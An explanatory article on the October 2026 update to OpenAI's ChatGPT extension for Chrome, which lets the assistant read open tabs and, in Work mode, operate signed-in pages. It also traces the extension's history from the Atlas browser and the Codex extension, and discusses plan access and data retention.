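# ChatGPT in Chrome: the October 2026 extension update that reads and controls open tabs

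## What OpenAI announced on 15 October 2026

The ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome connects OpenAI's assistant to the web pages a user has open. OpenAI announced a large update to the extension on 15 October 2026, in a thread on X. OpenAI wrote that the update lets ChatGPT gather information from a user's open tabs and, in a mode called Work, operate them to send messages, fill out forms and download files. Two months earlier, OpenAI had shut down its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas.

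### Tabs, sessions, agents and context

A tab is one open page in a browser window, and people often keep many open in the background while they look at another. A browser extension is a small program that the user installs in the browser. It can add a button or panel to the window, and it can read and change pages within the permissions the user grants. Chrome lists those permissions when the user installs the extension.

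Much of this extension's usefulness and risk comes from signed-in sessions. After someone logs in to a website, the site keeps recognising that browser for a while, usually through a small stored file called a cookie, so the user doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Anything done in the tab during that time is done in the user's name. An email sent from an open Gmail tab, for example, shows the user's address whether a person or a program sent it. The extension can act within these sessions, unlike a chatbot that fetches a public page from a pasted link. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives this as a reason to choose the extension, since ChatGPT can read an internal company dashboard or fill out a form on a site where the user has already logged in.

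An AI agent carries out the steps of a task, while a plain chatbot only answers. Owen (2026), in *What ChatGPT reading your Chrome tabs means for you*, gives the example of an agent filling out a form instead of telling you how to do it. Owen compares letting ChatGPT read tabs to letting a colleague look over your shoulder, and letting it control them to handing that colleague your keyboard. But unlike a colleague, who would ignore odd text hidden on a web page, a model processes everything on the page, including text that someone planted to mislead it.

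Context is the text, images and tool results available to the model when it produces an answer or an action. A page open in a tab has no influence on ChatGPT until some of its content enters the context. This also matters for privacy. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for the extension's earlier Codex version that it stores browser activity only when that activity becomes part of the context, for instance as page text, screenshots or tool calls. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models behind Work, has a default context window of 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for a great many ordinary web pages.

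The October announcement is hard to follow without knowing the three parts of ChatGPT, which are Chat, Work and Codex. According to OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, Chat is for asking questions, searching and brainstorming. Work is for researching a topic, analysing information, or producing something finished such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. Codex is for writing and debugging code, running tests and reviewing changes. Work is the newest part. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced it on 9 July 2026 as an agent for longer tasks that lets users follow its progress and approve important actions. In the desktop app, a top-level switch separates ChatGPT from Codex, and inside ChatGPT the user picks Chat or Work.

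### The thread, post by post

OpenAI announced the update in a thread from the official ChatGPT account, which Rijo (2026) covered post by post for the news site PPC Land in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*. In the opening post, OpenAI promised "a few big upgrades" and said it was "bringing the power of computer use to anyone who uses Chrome". That post had 1.2 million views and 8,300 likes by the time Rijo captured the thread. "Computer use" is the general term for a model operating software as a person would, by looking, clicking and typing. It is also the name of a separate ChatGPT feature for operating desktop apps, whereas the October update concerns the browser.

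OpenAI then divided the new abilities by mode. In Chat, ChatGPT "can look across your open tabs and gather info". In Work, it can "control your Chrome tabs", which OpenAI said includes sending messages, filling out forms and downloading files. OpenAI added that it can also sort and group open tabs. Rijo treats this division as the core of the release, and that seems right. In Chat, the assistant answers using text from pages the browser has already loaded. In Work, it clicks, types and submits, typically on sites where the user is signed in. Owen points out that a wrong message or form can be hard to take back, whereas a wrong summary requires only a second reading.

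The second post, which included a 48-second video, was about side chat, the panel that opens beside a web page. OpenAI described it as a major upgrade, with "the full power of ChatGPT" in the browser. The user's entire ChatGPT history is available in the panel, and the user can choose either Chat or Work there without leaving the site. Digital Matters' *The ChatGPT Chrome Extension Now Acts on Your Tabs* (2026), a guide for IT staff, adds details from OpenAI's documentation. A side chat stays with the tab where the user opened it, and the conversation also appears in the ChatGPT app. The user can highlight text on the page to bring it into the chat, or right-click and choose "Ask ChatGPT".

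Access to earlier conversations and plugins (connections to services such as Gmail) lets ChatGPT bring material from elsewhere into the page. A panel limited to the page beside it could do little more than summarise that page. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the example of pulling receipts out of Gmail and submitting them on an employer's reimbursement page.

In the third post OpenAI suggested things to ask for. Rijo counts seven example prompts in the report for 9to5Google by Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT gets deeper Google Chrome integration including control over tabs*. Three of them need only reading:

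- compare three couches by dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy;
- check several pricing pages against a list of requirements and find the plan that meets them all;
- explain an article in plain English, with its main argument and evidence.

The other four tasks are more involved. In one, ChatGPT compares contractors across all the open tabs and drafts an email to the one that suits a home renovation. In another, it adds vendors from several tabs to the user's comparison sheet, with prices, features and source links. In the third, it fills out an event registration form from a brief, with the instruction to "stop before submitting". In the last, it fills out a form before a visit to a new dentist and adds the appointment to the user's work and personal calendars.

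OpenAI chose these prompts rather carefully. It lists sending messages first among the things Work can do, but none of the seven prompts includes an instruction to send a message or submit a form. The email is a draft, and the registration stops before the final click. The calendar entries and the comparison sheet change something outside the chat, but a user can easily undo both. Gangwar's reimbursement example goes a step further than any of the seven.

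A fourth post linked to the extension's Chrome Web Store page, where OpenAI sums up the product as "Control your browser with ChatGPT". The thread ended with the line "Available for all ChatGPT plans."

Some of these features were older than the thread suggested. In its notes for 31 August, OpenAI had already told Work and Codex users that they could mention open tabs as context or request browser tasks from the desktop app. The October update extended tab reading to people in Chat, rebuilt the side chat, and brought these features to a far larger audience. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) reproduces a passage in which The Verge likened the tab control to "auto browse", a feature Google had built on its Gemini assistant.

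### Installing the extension and tagging Chrome

The user first installs the extension. OpenAI's instructions are to open the ChatGPT desktop app, select ChatGPT, choose Work and open the Plugins page. Three plugins there look alike, but Computer Use is for desktop apps, Browser is for the browser built into the ChatGPT app, and Chrome is for the user's regular browser. Choosing Chrome leads to the extension, and the user then has to approve its permissions.

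After that, the user brings the browser into a conversation by tagging it in the request, much like an @-mention in Slack. The dentist prompt, for example, contains the tag "@chrome". Relying on The Verge's report, Owen writes that this works in both ChatGPT's web app and its desktop app, and advises readers to assume that tagging Chrome brings their open tabs into the chat. This could include a payroll page or a customer record, so Owen suggests closing such tabs first. A user who is already on the relevant page can open side chat there instead of using the tag.

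OpenAI's documentation and its thread do not quite match on where a task can start. According to Digital Matters, OpenAI writes in the documentation that browser tasks start in a Work or Codex chat, but describes Chat looking across open tabs in the thread. The two agree if "browser task" means operating a page and not just reading one, which is how Digital Matters presents it in its comparison of the modes.

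The extension is one of several ways ChatGPT can use a browser. Work on the web and on phones has a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's servers. The desktop app has a built-in browser with separate state. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the built-in browser for public pages and for testing websites under development, and the extension for tasks that need the existing Chrome profile, a signed-in session, open tabs or other Chrome extensions. OpenAI also tells users to check which account is active before they let ChatGPT continue, which is sensible for anyone who keeps a personal and a work account in the same browser.

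On 19 October, Digital Matters found that the store listing showed version 1.26.1005.11759, last updated on 15 October, with 7,000,000 users. That figure includes everyone who has the extension, even people who installed it months earlier for Codex or the older side panel, so it is a poor measure of the response to the October thread. It also does not show how many people have let ChatGPT operate a tab. OpenAI made the extension available in Microsoft Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi on 31 August, though Opera users do not get side chat.

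### Which plans include it

OpenAI offers several ChatGPT plans. Free costs nothing, Go is a paid plan with fewer features than Plus and Pro, and Business, Enterprise and Edu are for organisations. Gangwar took the phrase "Available for all ChatGPT plans" literally and reported that the new features reach every user, including those who pay nothing. Rijo wrote that anyone can download the extension, but that it was unclear whether tab control works on every plan.

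The doubt arises because tab control is part of Work, and access to Work depends on where a person opens ChatGPT. When Work launched on 9 July, OpenAI rolled it out on web and mobile to paid plans "except Free and Go". In the desktop app, however, Chat, Work and Codex were available on every plan, including Free, according to OpenAI's launch post, *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*. On 16 July, OpenAI said an updated desktop app, with a choice between Chat and Work, was live for all plans on macOS and Windows.

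OpenAI has since kept Work on web and mobile limited to "eligible paid plans", according to a version of its help article on Work and Codex. That version was very probably written after the Chrome update, because it lists GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that does not appear in the release notes up to 30 October.

The most likely reading is that a Free or Go user can have ChatGPT operate Chrome tabs by starting from the desktop app, but not from the ChatGPT website. Codex follows a similar pattern. According to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*, every plan includes Codex, but Free and Go leave out Codex Cloud, the version that runs on OpenAI's machines. By the same logic, an extension that works in the user's own browser would naturally be available on Free and Go. This is an inference, and it is least certain for side chat, which is neither the website nor the desktop app. OpenAI advertised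 Work in side chat for all plans without mentioning the July restriction.

OpenAI says Work has the same usage structure as Codex, with an included amount and additional credits beyond it. Two people with tab control may therefore be able to use it to very different extents. In company and school accounts, workspace settings can restrict it further.

As of 31 October, OpenAI's release notes had no entry for the Chrome update. Under 15 October, they listed new voices for ChatGPT, a plan for academic laboratories and the end of a limit on how many websites a subscriber can build with ChatGPT. For most launches that month, OpenAI specified the eligible plans, and often the regions and pace of the rollout. For the Chrome update, it gave only the five words at the end of the thread.

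## From the Atlas browser to an extension for Chrome

OpenAI spent most of a year on its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas, before it came to rely on an extension. It has now tried all three ways to put an assistant into someone's browsing: building a whole browser, adding an extension to another company's browser, and running a separate browser inside an app or on a server.

### Whose browser it is

A company that makes a browser controls what appears in a new tab, where a search from the address bar goes and what the browser remembers. When Atlas came out, the analyst firm Forrester pointed out in *Don't Call It A Browser War* that owning a browser would let OpenAI track what people do outside ChatGPT. It would also let OpenAI handle logins, which Forrester thought could bring shopping by AI agents close to reality. But the company also has to keep a whole browser secure and persuade people to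 switch to it.

An extension can see nearly as much as a browser can, but it runs in a browser made by another company. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the manual for the version released in May 2026, lists permissions including reading and changing data on all websites and using the page debugger, a developer tool for inspecting and operating a page. The user keeps their existing browser, with its passwords, bookmarks and signed-in sessions. Google decides which permissions exist and which need an extra step. For example, before Codex could upload a file from the user's computer, the user had to open Chrome's extension settings and turn on "Allow access to file URLs".

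OpenAI has full control over the built-in browser in its desktop app and the cloud browser on its servers, but neither starts with the logins in the user's Chrome profile. Each also shows OpenAI only what happens inside it. Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro users have been able to sign in to some websites in the cloud browser and let ChatGPT continue on its own. OpenAI says the model never sees the username or password.

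The built-in browser also supports "site tools", which the extension does not. OpenAI added them on 31 August. They let ChatGPT call functions that a website provides for the purpose, instead of finding and clicking the right button.

### Atlas, October 2025 to August 2026

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, for macOS only. It was available worldwide on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and as a beta for Business, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI built it on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, according to Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* described the first version as surprisingly bare, a stripped-down Chrome with OpenAI's services in place of Google's.

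The main addition was a sidebar called Ask ChatGPT, which could summarise or analyse the page beside it. ChatGPT could also help users write in any form field. An optional feature called browser memories let ChatGPT keep details from the pages users visited and use them later, for instance to find an article they had read. Users could hide individual sites with a toggle in the address bar, and clearing the browsing history deleted the memories. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reports that OpenAI promised not to train its models on browsing data unless people opted in, and not to use business users' data at all.

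Of Atlas's features, browser memories made the most use of OpenAI owning the browser, because they let ChatGPT learn from ordinary browsing, including pages where the user had not asked it anything.

Paying users also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT carried out tasks such as filling a shopping cart with groceries. It could work in the user's signed-in sessions or in a logged-out mode. At launch, OpenAI barred the agent from downloading files, running code in the browser, installing extensions, opening files on the computer or reading the user's ChatGPT memories. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes in the site's own earlier test.

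The release notes list 17 Atlas updates in the 20 weeks after launch, many of which brought the browser closer to what Chrome users already had. OpenAI added extension importing in November, separate profiles in December and tab groups in January. Two early updates fixed typing in Korean and Japanese and the connection to the password manager 1Password. In November OpenAI also let users make Google their default search engine, even though Atlas was built around ChatGPT. Other updates added AI features, such as automatic tab sorting in February.

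The last update in the notes, on 10 March 2026, added support for several ChatGPT accounts. At launch, BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's Atlas is more about ChatGPT than the web* reported that OpenAI was working on versions for Windows, iOS and Android, but none of these appears in the notes.

On 9 July 2026, the day it launched ChatGPT Work, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. OpenAI's help article *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* told users to export their bookmarks as an HTML file and import it into a browser such as Chrome. Open tabs and browsing history would not transfer, so users had to bookmark or copy any page they wanted to keep. They would keep their ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI stores separately from the browser's data.

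OpenAI wrote in its general release notes that users could export cookies and passwords to the ChatGPT desktop app, but in the help article it offered cookie export only "where available" and warned that other browsers could not import active sessions. This probably means that people who moved to the desktop app could keep some of their logins, while people who moved to Chrome had to sign in again on any site where they weren't already signed in through Chrome.

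### How the Codex extension became the ChatGPT extension

OpenAI released its first Chrome extension, ChatGPT search, in 2024. It makes ChatGPT the default search engine in Chrome, so questions typed in the address bar go to ChatGPT, but it can't operate a page. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI had two separate extensions in the Chrome Web Store, ChatGPT search and the day-old Codex. Anyone who dates the current ChatGPT extension to 2024 has probably confused it with ChatGPT search.

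OpenAI released the Codex extension on 7 May 2026. It had noticed that people mostly used Computer Use in the Codex app for browser work, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Now Works in Chrome With New Extension* (2026). Computer Use took over the browser while it worked. The extension let Codex work in a Chrome tab group of several background tabs while the user kept using another tab, according to Neowin's *OpenAI Codex can now work directly in Chrome on macOS and Windows*.

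OpenAI pitched the extension to programmers. In its announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome*, OpenAI promised help with "browser dev work" such as testing web apps. But its store listing, *Codex*, also mentioned updating records, reviewing dashboards and filling out forms on sites the user was already signed in to. In one example in the manual, Codex opens Salesforce, a customer database, and updates an account from call notes. This is office work very close to what OpenAI advertised for Work mode five months later.

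The current listing, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, is the former Codex extension under a new name. Each item in the Chrome Web Store has an identifier in its web address that stays the same when the developer changes the name or description. The ChatGPT listing has the same identifier as the extension in OpenAI's May manual for Codex. OpenAI was already calling the extension ChatGPT in its release notes for 9 July, two months after the launch.

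As a result, people who had installed the extension for Codex would have received the new features through Chrome's automatic updates. The extension grew from 109 kilobytes in May to almost 6 megabytes in December. It had 400,000 users in May, 7 million in mid-October and 11 million by 2 December.

OpenAI added side chat to the extension in July. It announced the feature on the same day as the end of Atlas. In a 30 July post, which appears in TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs*, it said users could now ask side chat about a YouTube video, refer to their open tabs or highlight text on a page. Not everyone got the feature at once, and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just got a major upgrade* warned that readers might install the extension and still have to wait. The last big step before October came on 31 August, when OpenAI released the extension for Edge, Brave, Opera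 and Vivaldi.

### What was new in October

Most of what OpenAI announced on 15 October already existed in some part of ChatGPT.

| Ability | Before October | With the October update |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on signed-in websites | Codex from 7 May; Work in the desktop app by 31 August | Offered to all Chrome users as part of Work |
| Sorting and grouping tabs | Codex from 7 May | Offered as part of Work |
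| Reading several open tabs | Side chat from 30 July; Work and Codex from 31 August | Also in Chat, when the user tags Chrome |
| Starting from the ChatGPT website | OpenAI's instructions began in the desktop app | Website or desktop app |
| Using the panel beside a page | Questions and longer tasks from July | Full chat history, with a choice of Chat or Work |

The update mainly widened access to tab control, which had previously required Codex or the desktop app. Gangwar adds that ChatGPT can use information from earlier chats when it fills out a form. Atlas's agent could not have done this at launch, because OpenAI had blocked its access to ChatGPT's memories.

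### Why OpenAI closed Atlas

James Sun, who announced the closure of Atlas for OpenAI on X, thanked the users who "took a leap of faith on a new browser." He said they had taught OpenAI how agents could help with browsing, and that the company was now applying those lessons in the new products. OpenAI also wrote in its launch post for Work, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), that the desktop and Chrome features built on Atlas.

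There is good evidence that this describes where the features went. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* reports that Sun's list for the browser in the desktop app included password managers, autofill, downloads, printing and multiple tabs. But this doesn't explain why Atlas had to close, since OpenAI could have used the same lessons in its other products and kept the browser.

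Reports about the company's priorities offer a better explanation. In March 2026, MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that OpenAI wanted to combine the three products in one Mac app. According to the story, some of OpenAI's standalone products had not caught on with customers, executives were looking for areas to deprioritise, and the company was trying to recover ground after the successes of its rival Anthropic. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) also attributed the closure in July to consolidation and a cut in side projects.

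This explanation has the strongest evidence, because the report came more than three months before the closure and gave a fairly accurate description of the app OpenAI later released. The explanation also fits the release notes for Atlas, which end ten days before the MacRumors article. However, OpenAI planned to merge Atlas into the new app rather than drop it as a distraction. The story also doesn't establish that Atlas was one of the products that had failed to catch on.

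It is plausible that few people used Atlas, but the evidence is indirect. At launch, the Platformer reviewer wrote that Atlas struggled to give people a reason to stop using ChatGPT in the app or their existing browser, and that no AI browser had yet taken many users from Chrome. Atlas ran only on Macs, so it could never have reached most computer users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is shutting down its AI browser* gave as one reason for the closure that OpenAI was moving the features to products with many more users. OpenAI gave no user count for Atlas when it announced the closure, but it reported in the same post that more than 5 million people used Codex every week. OpenAI would probably have mentioned an impressive number for Atlas, though this is a guess about its motives.

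Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) argued that OpenAI had split Atlas between the desktop app and the Chrome extension, and disagreed with the many headlines that called the browser dead. Other publications had recalled that Fidji Simo, then an executive at OpenAI, told staff in March to avoid "side quests". Engadget doubted that OpenAI saw Atlas as one, and agreed with Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch that the company had come to see the browser as a feature.

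The later releases mostly support Engadget's view. OpenAI kept adding to both halves, and on 13 August, four days after Atlas was due to shut down, it introduced Computer History, an optional Mac feature that lets ChatGPT refer back to a user's activity in chosen apps and websites. This is close to what browser memories did. Still, Engadget conceded that the new products were not a one-for-one replacement for Atlas. People who used Atlas as their everyday browser, with their tabs, history and ChatGPT in one place, lost the most.

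These explanations are compatible. OpenAI was merging its products, its browser was available only to Mac users, and the Codex extension had just shown that an agent could work in a user's signed-in browser without OpenAI supplying its own. The reports don't establish how much each factor influenced the decision.

### Working inside Google's browser

The main argument for the extension is that people don't have to switch browsers. *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas*, a blog post about the closure, gives this as the extension's advantage. OpenAI also no longer has to persuade people to trust a new browser with their passwords, or use its updates to add browser features such as tab groups. The growth in installations since May suggests that this approach works.

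But OpenAI now depends on Google in a way that it didn't with Atlas. Atlas contained a lot of Google's code through Chromium, the open-source project that Google leads, but OpenAI could change its own copy and distribute the result itself. For the extension, Google sets the permissions, runs the store and delivers the updates. Google also competes with OpenAI, since it builds its own assistant, Gemini, into Chrome and, as Google's *The new era of browsing* describes, connects it to services such as Gmail. A change in Google's rules for extensions could therefore weaken a rival product.

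OpenAI clearly once thought owning the browser was very valuable. In April 2025, it publicly expressed interest in buying Chrome, according to *OpenAI looks for its “Google Chrome” moment with new Atlas web browser*. The same article cites a Reuters report that a browser would give OpenAI more direct access to user data beyond what people type into ChatGPT. OpenAI gave up part of that access with the extension, because OpenAI stores only the browsing that enters a task's context, though many users will count this as an advantage.

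Support for Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi reduces the risk only somewhat. It lets OpenAI reach people who don't use Chrome, but all four browsers are based on Chromium, so a change to Chromium could affect them too. The extension doesn't support Firefox or Safari, which is awkward for former Atlas users who go back to Safari. Atlas was a Mac product, and OpenAI added help for people coming from Safari as late as January.

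The extension is a better way to reach people, but it leaves OpenAI more vulnerable to obstruction by Google. OpenAI has kept some protection by continuing to develop the built-in browser and the cloud browser, where it can add features without Google's permission. But neither is the browser where people are already signed in, which is what makes the extension so useful.

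## Chat mode: reading open tabs

When ChatGPT reads a tab, the extension copies text or an image from the open page into the context. ChatGPT works from the version of the page the user sees, including their prices, language and account details.

Unlike reading a tab, a web search finds and fetches public pages without the user's login, so ChatGPT may get another country's prices, or nothing at all from a private site. Pasting gives the user exact control over what ChatGPT sees, but it is slow. Owen describes the old routine for comparing five vendors' pricing pages as copying and pasting five times, then checking whether anything got cut off. Reading a tab removes that work, but the user no longer knows exactly which words went into the chat. Acting on a tab means clicking or typing in it, which OpenAI reserves for Work mode.

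A question can need more than one of these. For example, Tom's Guide suggests asking side chat whether a claim in an article is accurate and having it cite the original source. The tab contains the claim, but the article is poor evidence that the claim is true, so ChatGPT also has to search the web.

### How a page enters the conversation

The broadest method is to tag Chrome and ask about something open. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, ChatGPT compares this week with last week on an open dashboard and explains the biggest changes. The user doesn't have to say which tab holds the dashboard.

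Mentioning a tab is more precise because it points ChatGPT to one page. Opening side chat from Chrome's toolbar does much the same for the page beside it. OpenAI presents side chat as a way to ask about a page without copying everything into a new conversation.

Highlighting is the narrowest method and the closest to pasting, because side chat opens with the selected passage attached. When TechRadar tried this, ChatGPT concentrated on the selected paragraphs, but that doesn't prove the rest of the page stayed out of the context. Someone who needs to be sure of that can still paste the passage into an ordinary chat.

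ChatGPT can probably read text in a tab that the user hasn't scrolled to, because a browser usually holds the text of the whole page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) similarly warn that Appshots, a desktop feature that sends ChatGPT a picture of an app window together with the window's text, can include text beyond the visible area.

### Every tab or only chosen ones

In its article on the October update, The Verge did not report whether tagging Chrome shows ChatGPT every open tab or lets the user pick which ones to share.

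OpenAI's wording suggests that ChatGPT can read all the open tabs or just one. One of the sample prompts that Rijo reproduces first asks ChatGPT to look at all the open tabs, while Digital Matters, which had OpenAI's current documentation, reports that users can also mention a single tab. Tagging Chrome probably gives ChatGPT access to all the open tabs, and the request then determines which ones it reads, so a question about three couches would give it no reason to read a payroll page.

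It is less clear how ChatGPT works out which tabs are relevant. An extension can read the list of open tabs, with their titles and addresses, before it reads any page's text. Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely*, the guide to a similar extension, lists one Chrome permission for opening, closing and switching tabs and another for reading text on pages. If OpenAI's extension starts with the list, ChatGPT could skip the text of an unrelated tab but would still see its title. The title alone can be revealing, since a webmail tab's title often includes the subject line of the open message.

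Owen's advice to close sensitive tabs before tagging Chrome is therefore sound, even though ChatGPT may not read all of them. A more lasting solution is to keep banking and medical sites in a separate Chrome profile without the extension, since OpenAI tells users to install it in the profile they want ChatGPT to use. Site approvals, which require the user's permission before ChatGPT uses a new website, may narrow access further.

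### Comparing three couches

OpenAI's couch prompt is a good test of reading because the shopper has already chosen the three pages, and ChatGPT only has to extract the dimensions, material, delivery time and return policy from each.

First, ChatGPT has to find the three tabs that show couches. It then searches the text of each page for the parts that match the four headings. Shops word these differently. One might write "lead time" where another writes "ships in", and the measurements might be in a specification list or in the middle of a paragraph. Finally, ChatGPT converts the measurements to one unit and puts the facts side by side.

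The table below uses three invented shop pages to show what it might find.

| | Couch A | Couch B | Couch C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 84 × 36 × 33 inches | 213 × 92 × 84 cm | Only in a diagram |
| Material | Linen blend, one of six fabrics | Polyester | Leather, with synthetic sides |
| Delivery time | 3–5 weeks in this fabric | Appears after the shopper enters a postcode | "In stock", with no date |
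| Return policy | 30 days, buyer pays for collection | On a separate page | Under a closed "Returns" heading |

Only couch A's column is straightforward. ChatGPT can convert couch B's measurements and determine that the two couches are almost exactly the same size. Most of the other gaps come from how shops build their pages.

Some content may not have loaded yet. For example, a page may fetch its return policy only when the shopper opens the heading, so there is no text to read before then. Chrome can also unload tabs that have been idle for a while to save memory. Opening each tab and expanding the relevant headings before asking should fix most cases of missing content.

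Other facts depend on choices the shopper hasn't made. Couch B's page shows no delivery time until someone enters a postcode, and couch A's delivery time applies only to the selected fabric. OpenAI's prompt doesn't include price, but most shoppers would ask about it, and the price shown is often only for the selected size and fabric.

Missing details are the most dangerous, because a blank cell looks unfinished and a model may fill it in. Couch B's return policy is on another page. ChatGPT shouldn't click through to that page in Chat mode, but it could search the web and find the policy for another country or for clearance items. It could also take a number from the wrong part of the page, such as the measurements of a different couch under "You may also like". Owen warns that an AI can misread a page and still sound confident, and a neat table makes the error harder to spot.

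A better prompt would tell ChatGPT to write "not stated" when a page doesn't include the information, and to quote the text it relied on for each delivery time and return policy. The tabs are still open, so the user can check a quotation in a few seconds.

On 7 October OpenAI introduced GPT-6 in Chat, with an interface that can show side-by-side comparisons as well as plain text. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still using tools and add findings later. A shopper might therefore see a comparison table before ChatGPT has finished reading the third page, and should wait for the full answer before choosing.

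OpenAI's video demonstration went beyond the written prompt. According to Gangwar, ChatGPT went through the sofa listings and compiled the best options based on everything it knew about the user. This recommendation relies on information that isn't in any of the tabs. If ChatGPT remembers that the user has a cat, it might rank the polyester couch above the linen one. This could be helpful, but the remembered fact may be out of date, so users should ask for the reasons behind the ranking.

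### What reviewers tried

TechRadar published the most detailed hands-on test, which used the version of side chat that OpenAI announced on 30 July. The reviewer avoided office tasks and tried three ordinary browsing tasks instead.

The first was a half-hour YouTube video about the history of Spider-Man in comics, films and games. The reviewer asked for six bullet points, the biggest differences between the comic and film versions, and timestamps for the sections about the PlayStation games. ChatGPT produced a structured overview and showed where those sections were. The reviewer could decide within a minute whether to watch the whole video.

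For the second test, the reviewer opened four tabs, with pages for a weather forecast, a museum, a pizza restaurant and a hiking guide, and asked ChatGPT to plan the best Saturday afternoon. It suggested hiking first, while the weather was good, then having pizza for lunch and visiting the museum, which stayed open later and offered shelter if it rained. The reviewer thought this felt much more like having an assistant than getting a summary of each page would.

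The plan combines facts from different pages, which is the main reason to let ChatGPT read several tabs at once. But the reviewer asked for an afternoon plan, and ChatGPT put a hike before lunch, so the day would have to start in the morning. ChatGPT also said the order would minimise driving. A forecast and three visitor pages wouldn't normally state that, so ChatGPT probably inferred it from the addresses or assumed it. The reviewer mentions neither point.

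In the third test, the reviewer highlighted three dense paragraphs of an astronomy article and asked ChatGPT to explain them to someone who enjoys space but has never studied physics. The reviewer expected to use this feature the most, because the text was already attached when the chat opened. Side chat also helped with recipes and shopping across several tabs, but it didn't quite become the reviewer's default way to use ChatGPT.

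Tom's Guide offered seven prompts to try with the same version. Besides the fact-check, they include turning a page into study notes, and sorting open tabs into groups and listing duplicates to close. The reporter called side chat a useful update and liked asking about a page without switching tabs, but the article doesn't show ChatGPT's answers to any of the prompts.

These articles are good evidence that reading tabs works and saves effort. They are much weaker evidence of accuracy, since neither reviewer describes checking the answers against the pages. They also predate the October update and were written before GPT-6 came to Chat, so the current version may do better on the same tasks.

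### What OpenAI receives and keeps

The model runs on OpenAI's servers, so a page has to leave the user's computer before ChatGPT can answer questions about it. In its manual for the Codex version, OpenAI says it doesn't keep a separate complete record of what the extension does in Chrome. It says it keeps only the activity that enters the context, which can include page text, summaries and messages. Digital Matters found the same policy in the current documentation in October.

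OpenAI doesn't get a log of everything the user browses, but the conversation can be a detailed record of the pages ChatGPT read. After the couch comparison, it may contain much of the text of three shop pages. Closing the tabs or signing out of the shops wouldn't remove that text from the chat.

How long OpenAI keeps it depends on the account and the feature. Magic Mirror Security's *ChatGPT browser assistants FAQs*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's policies, gives these periods for consumer accounts:

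- OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.
- It may keep temporary chats, which stay out of the chat history, for up to 30 days for safety monitoring.
- It removes screenshots and action logs from the older agent mode within 90 days after the user deletes the chat.

It isn't clear whether a screenshot from the Chrome extension falls under the 30-day or the 90-day limit. The summary doesn't cover the extension, and these figures come from a third party, so users with sensitive material should check OpenAI's current policy. The larger risk may be chats that are never deleted, because the periods for ordinary chats and agent tasks start only at deletion.

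On 20 October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which hide selected conversations from the regular history and search. OpenAI says locking a chat doesn't change its retention or model-improvement settings. In Enterprise and Edu accounts, the organisation's retention rules still apply, and locked chats remain in the message logs available for compliance checks. Locking a chat about a private page may therefore hide it from someone who picks up the user's phone, but not from OpenAI or an employer with access to those logs.

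According to the extension's manual, the user's ordinary data controls apply to page content in the context. The main one, "Improve the model for everyone", determines whether OpenAI can use a person's conversations to train its models. Anyone who leaves it on should assume that it covers text from their tabs as well as their questions.

Atlas had an extra switch under the same setting, called "Include web browsing", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*. The extension's manual doesn't mention one. The extension has less need for it because it doesn't send OpenAI the user's ordinary browsing in the background. But the switch would still be useful for people who are happy to share their questions and not their web pages.

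Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, which covers ChatGPT on Apple devices, says that when users sign in with a ChatGPT account, OpenAI may log their requests and attachments and train on them, subject to their settings. OpenAI must not train on requests made without an account. These terms don't apply to Chrome, where side chat shows the user's ChatGPT history and so needs an account.

Memories are information ChatGPT keeps from one conversation to the next. It can use relevant ones while it works in Chrome only if the user has turned memories on. The manual doesn't say whether ChatGPT can also save a new memory from a page it has read. A cautious user could turn memories off before asking about a medical record, for instance, and would lose only some personalisation.

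OpenAI generally advises users to keep secrets and highly sensitive data out of browser tasks unless the task requires them and the user is there to review each prompt.

### Is Chat mode really read-only?

In Chat mode, ChatGPT answers questions without changing the pages. The mode is read-only in practice, but Chrome doesn't enforce this. The extension's permission to change data on all websites applies in both modes, so OpenAI's software has to keep Chat from using it.

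Atlas had a similar division, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* told users to switch to agent mode when they wanted ChatGPT to navigate or click. Chat and Work share one panel, so it helps to check which mode is active before asking for something like "sort out this form".

Private messages are a harder case. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to look across all open tabs, and one of them shows a message from a friend about an illness. ChatGPT only reads the message, but the text may now be in the user's chat, where the user's retention and training settings apply to it. The friend hasn't agreed to this. If the user later shares the chat through a link, other people may be able to read any parts of the message that ChatGPT repeated.

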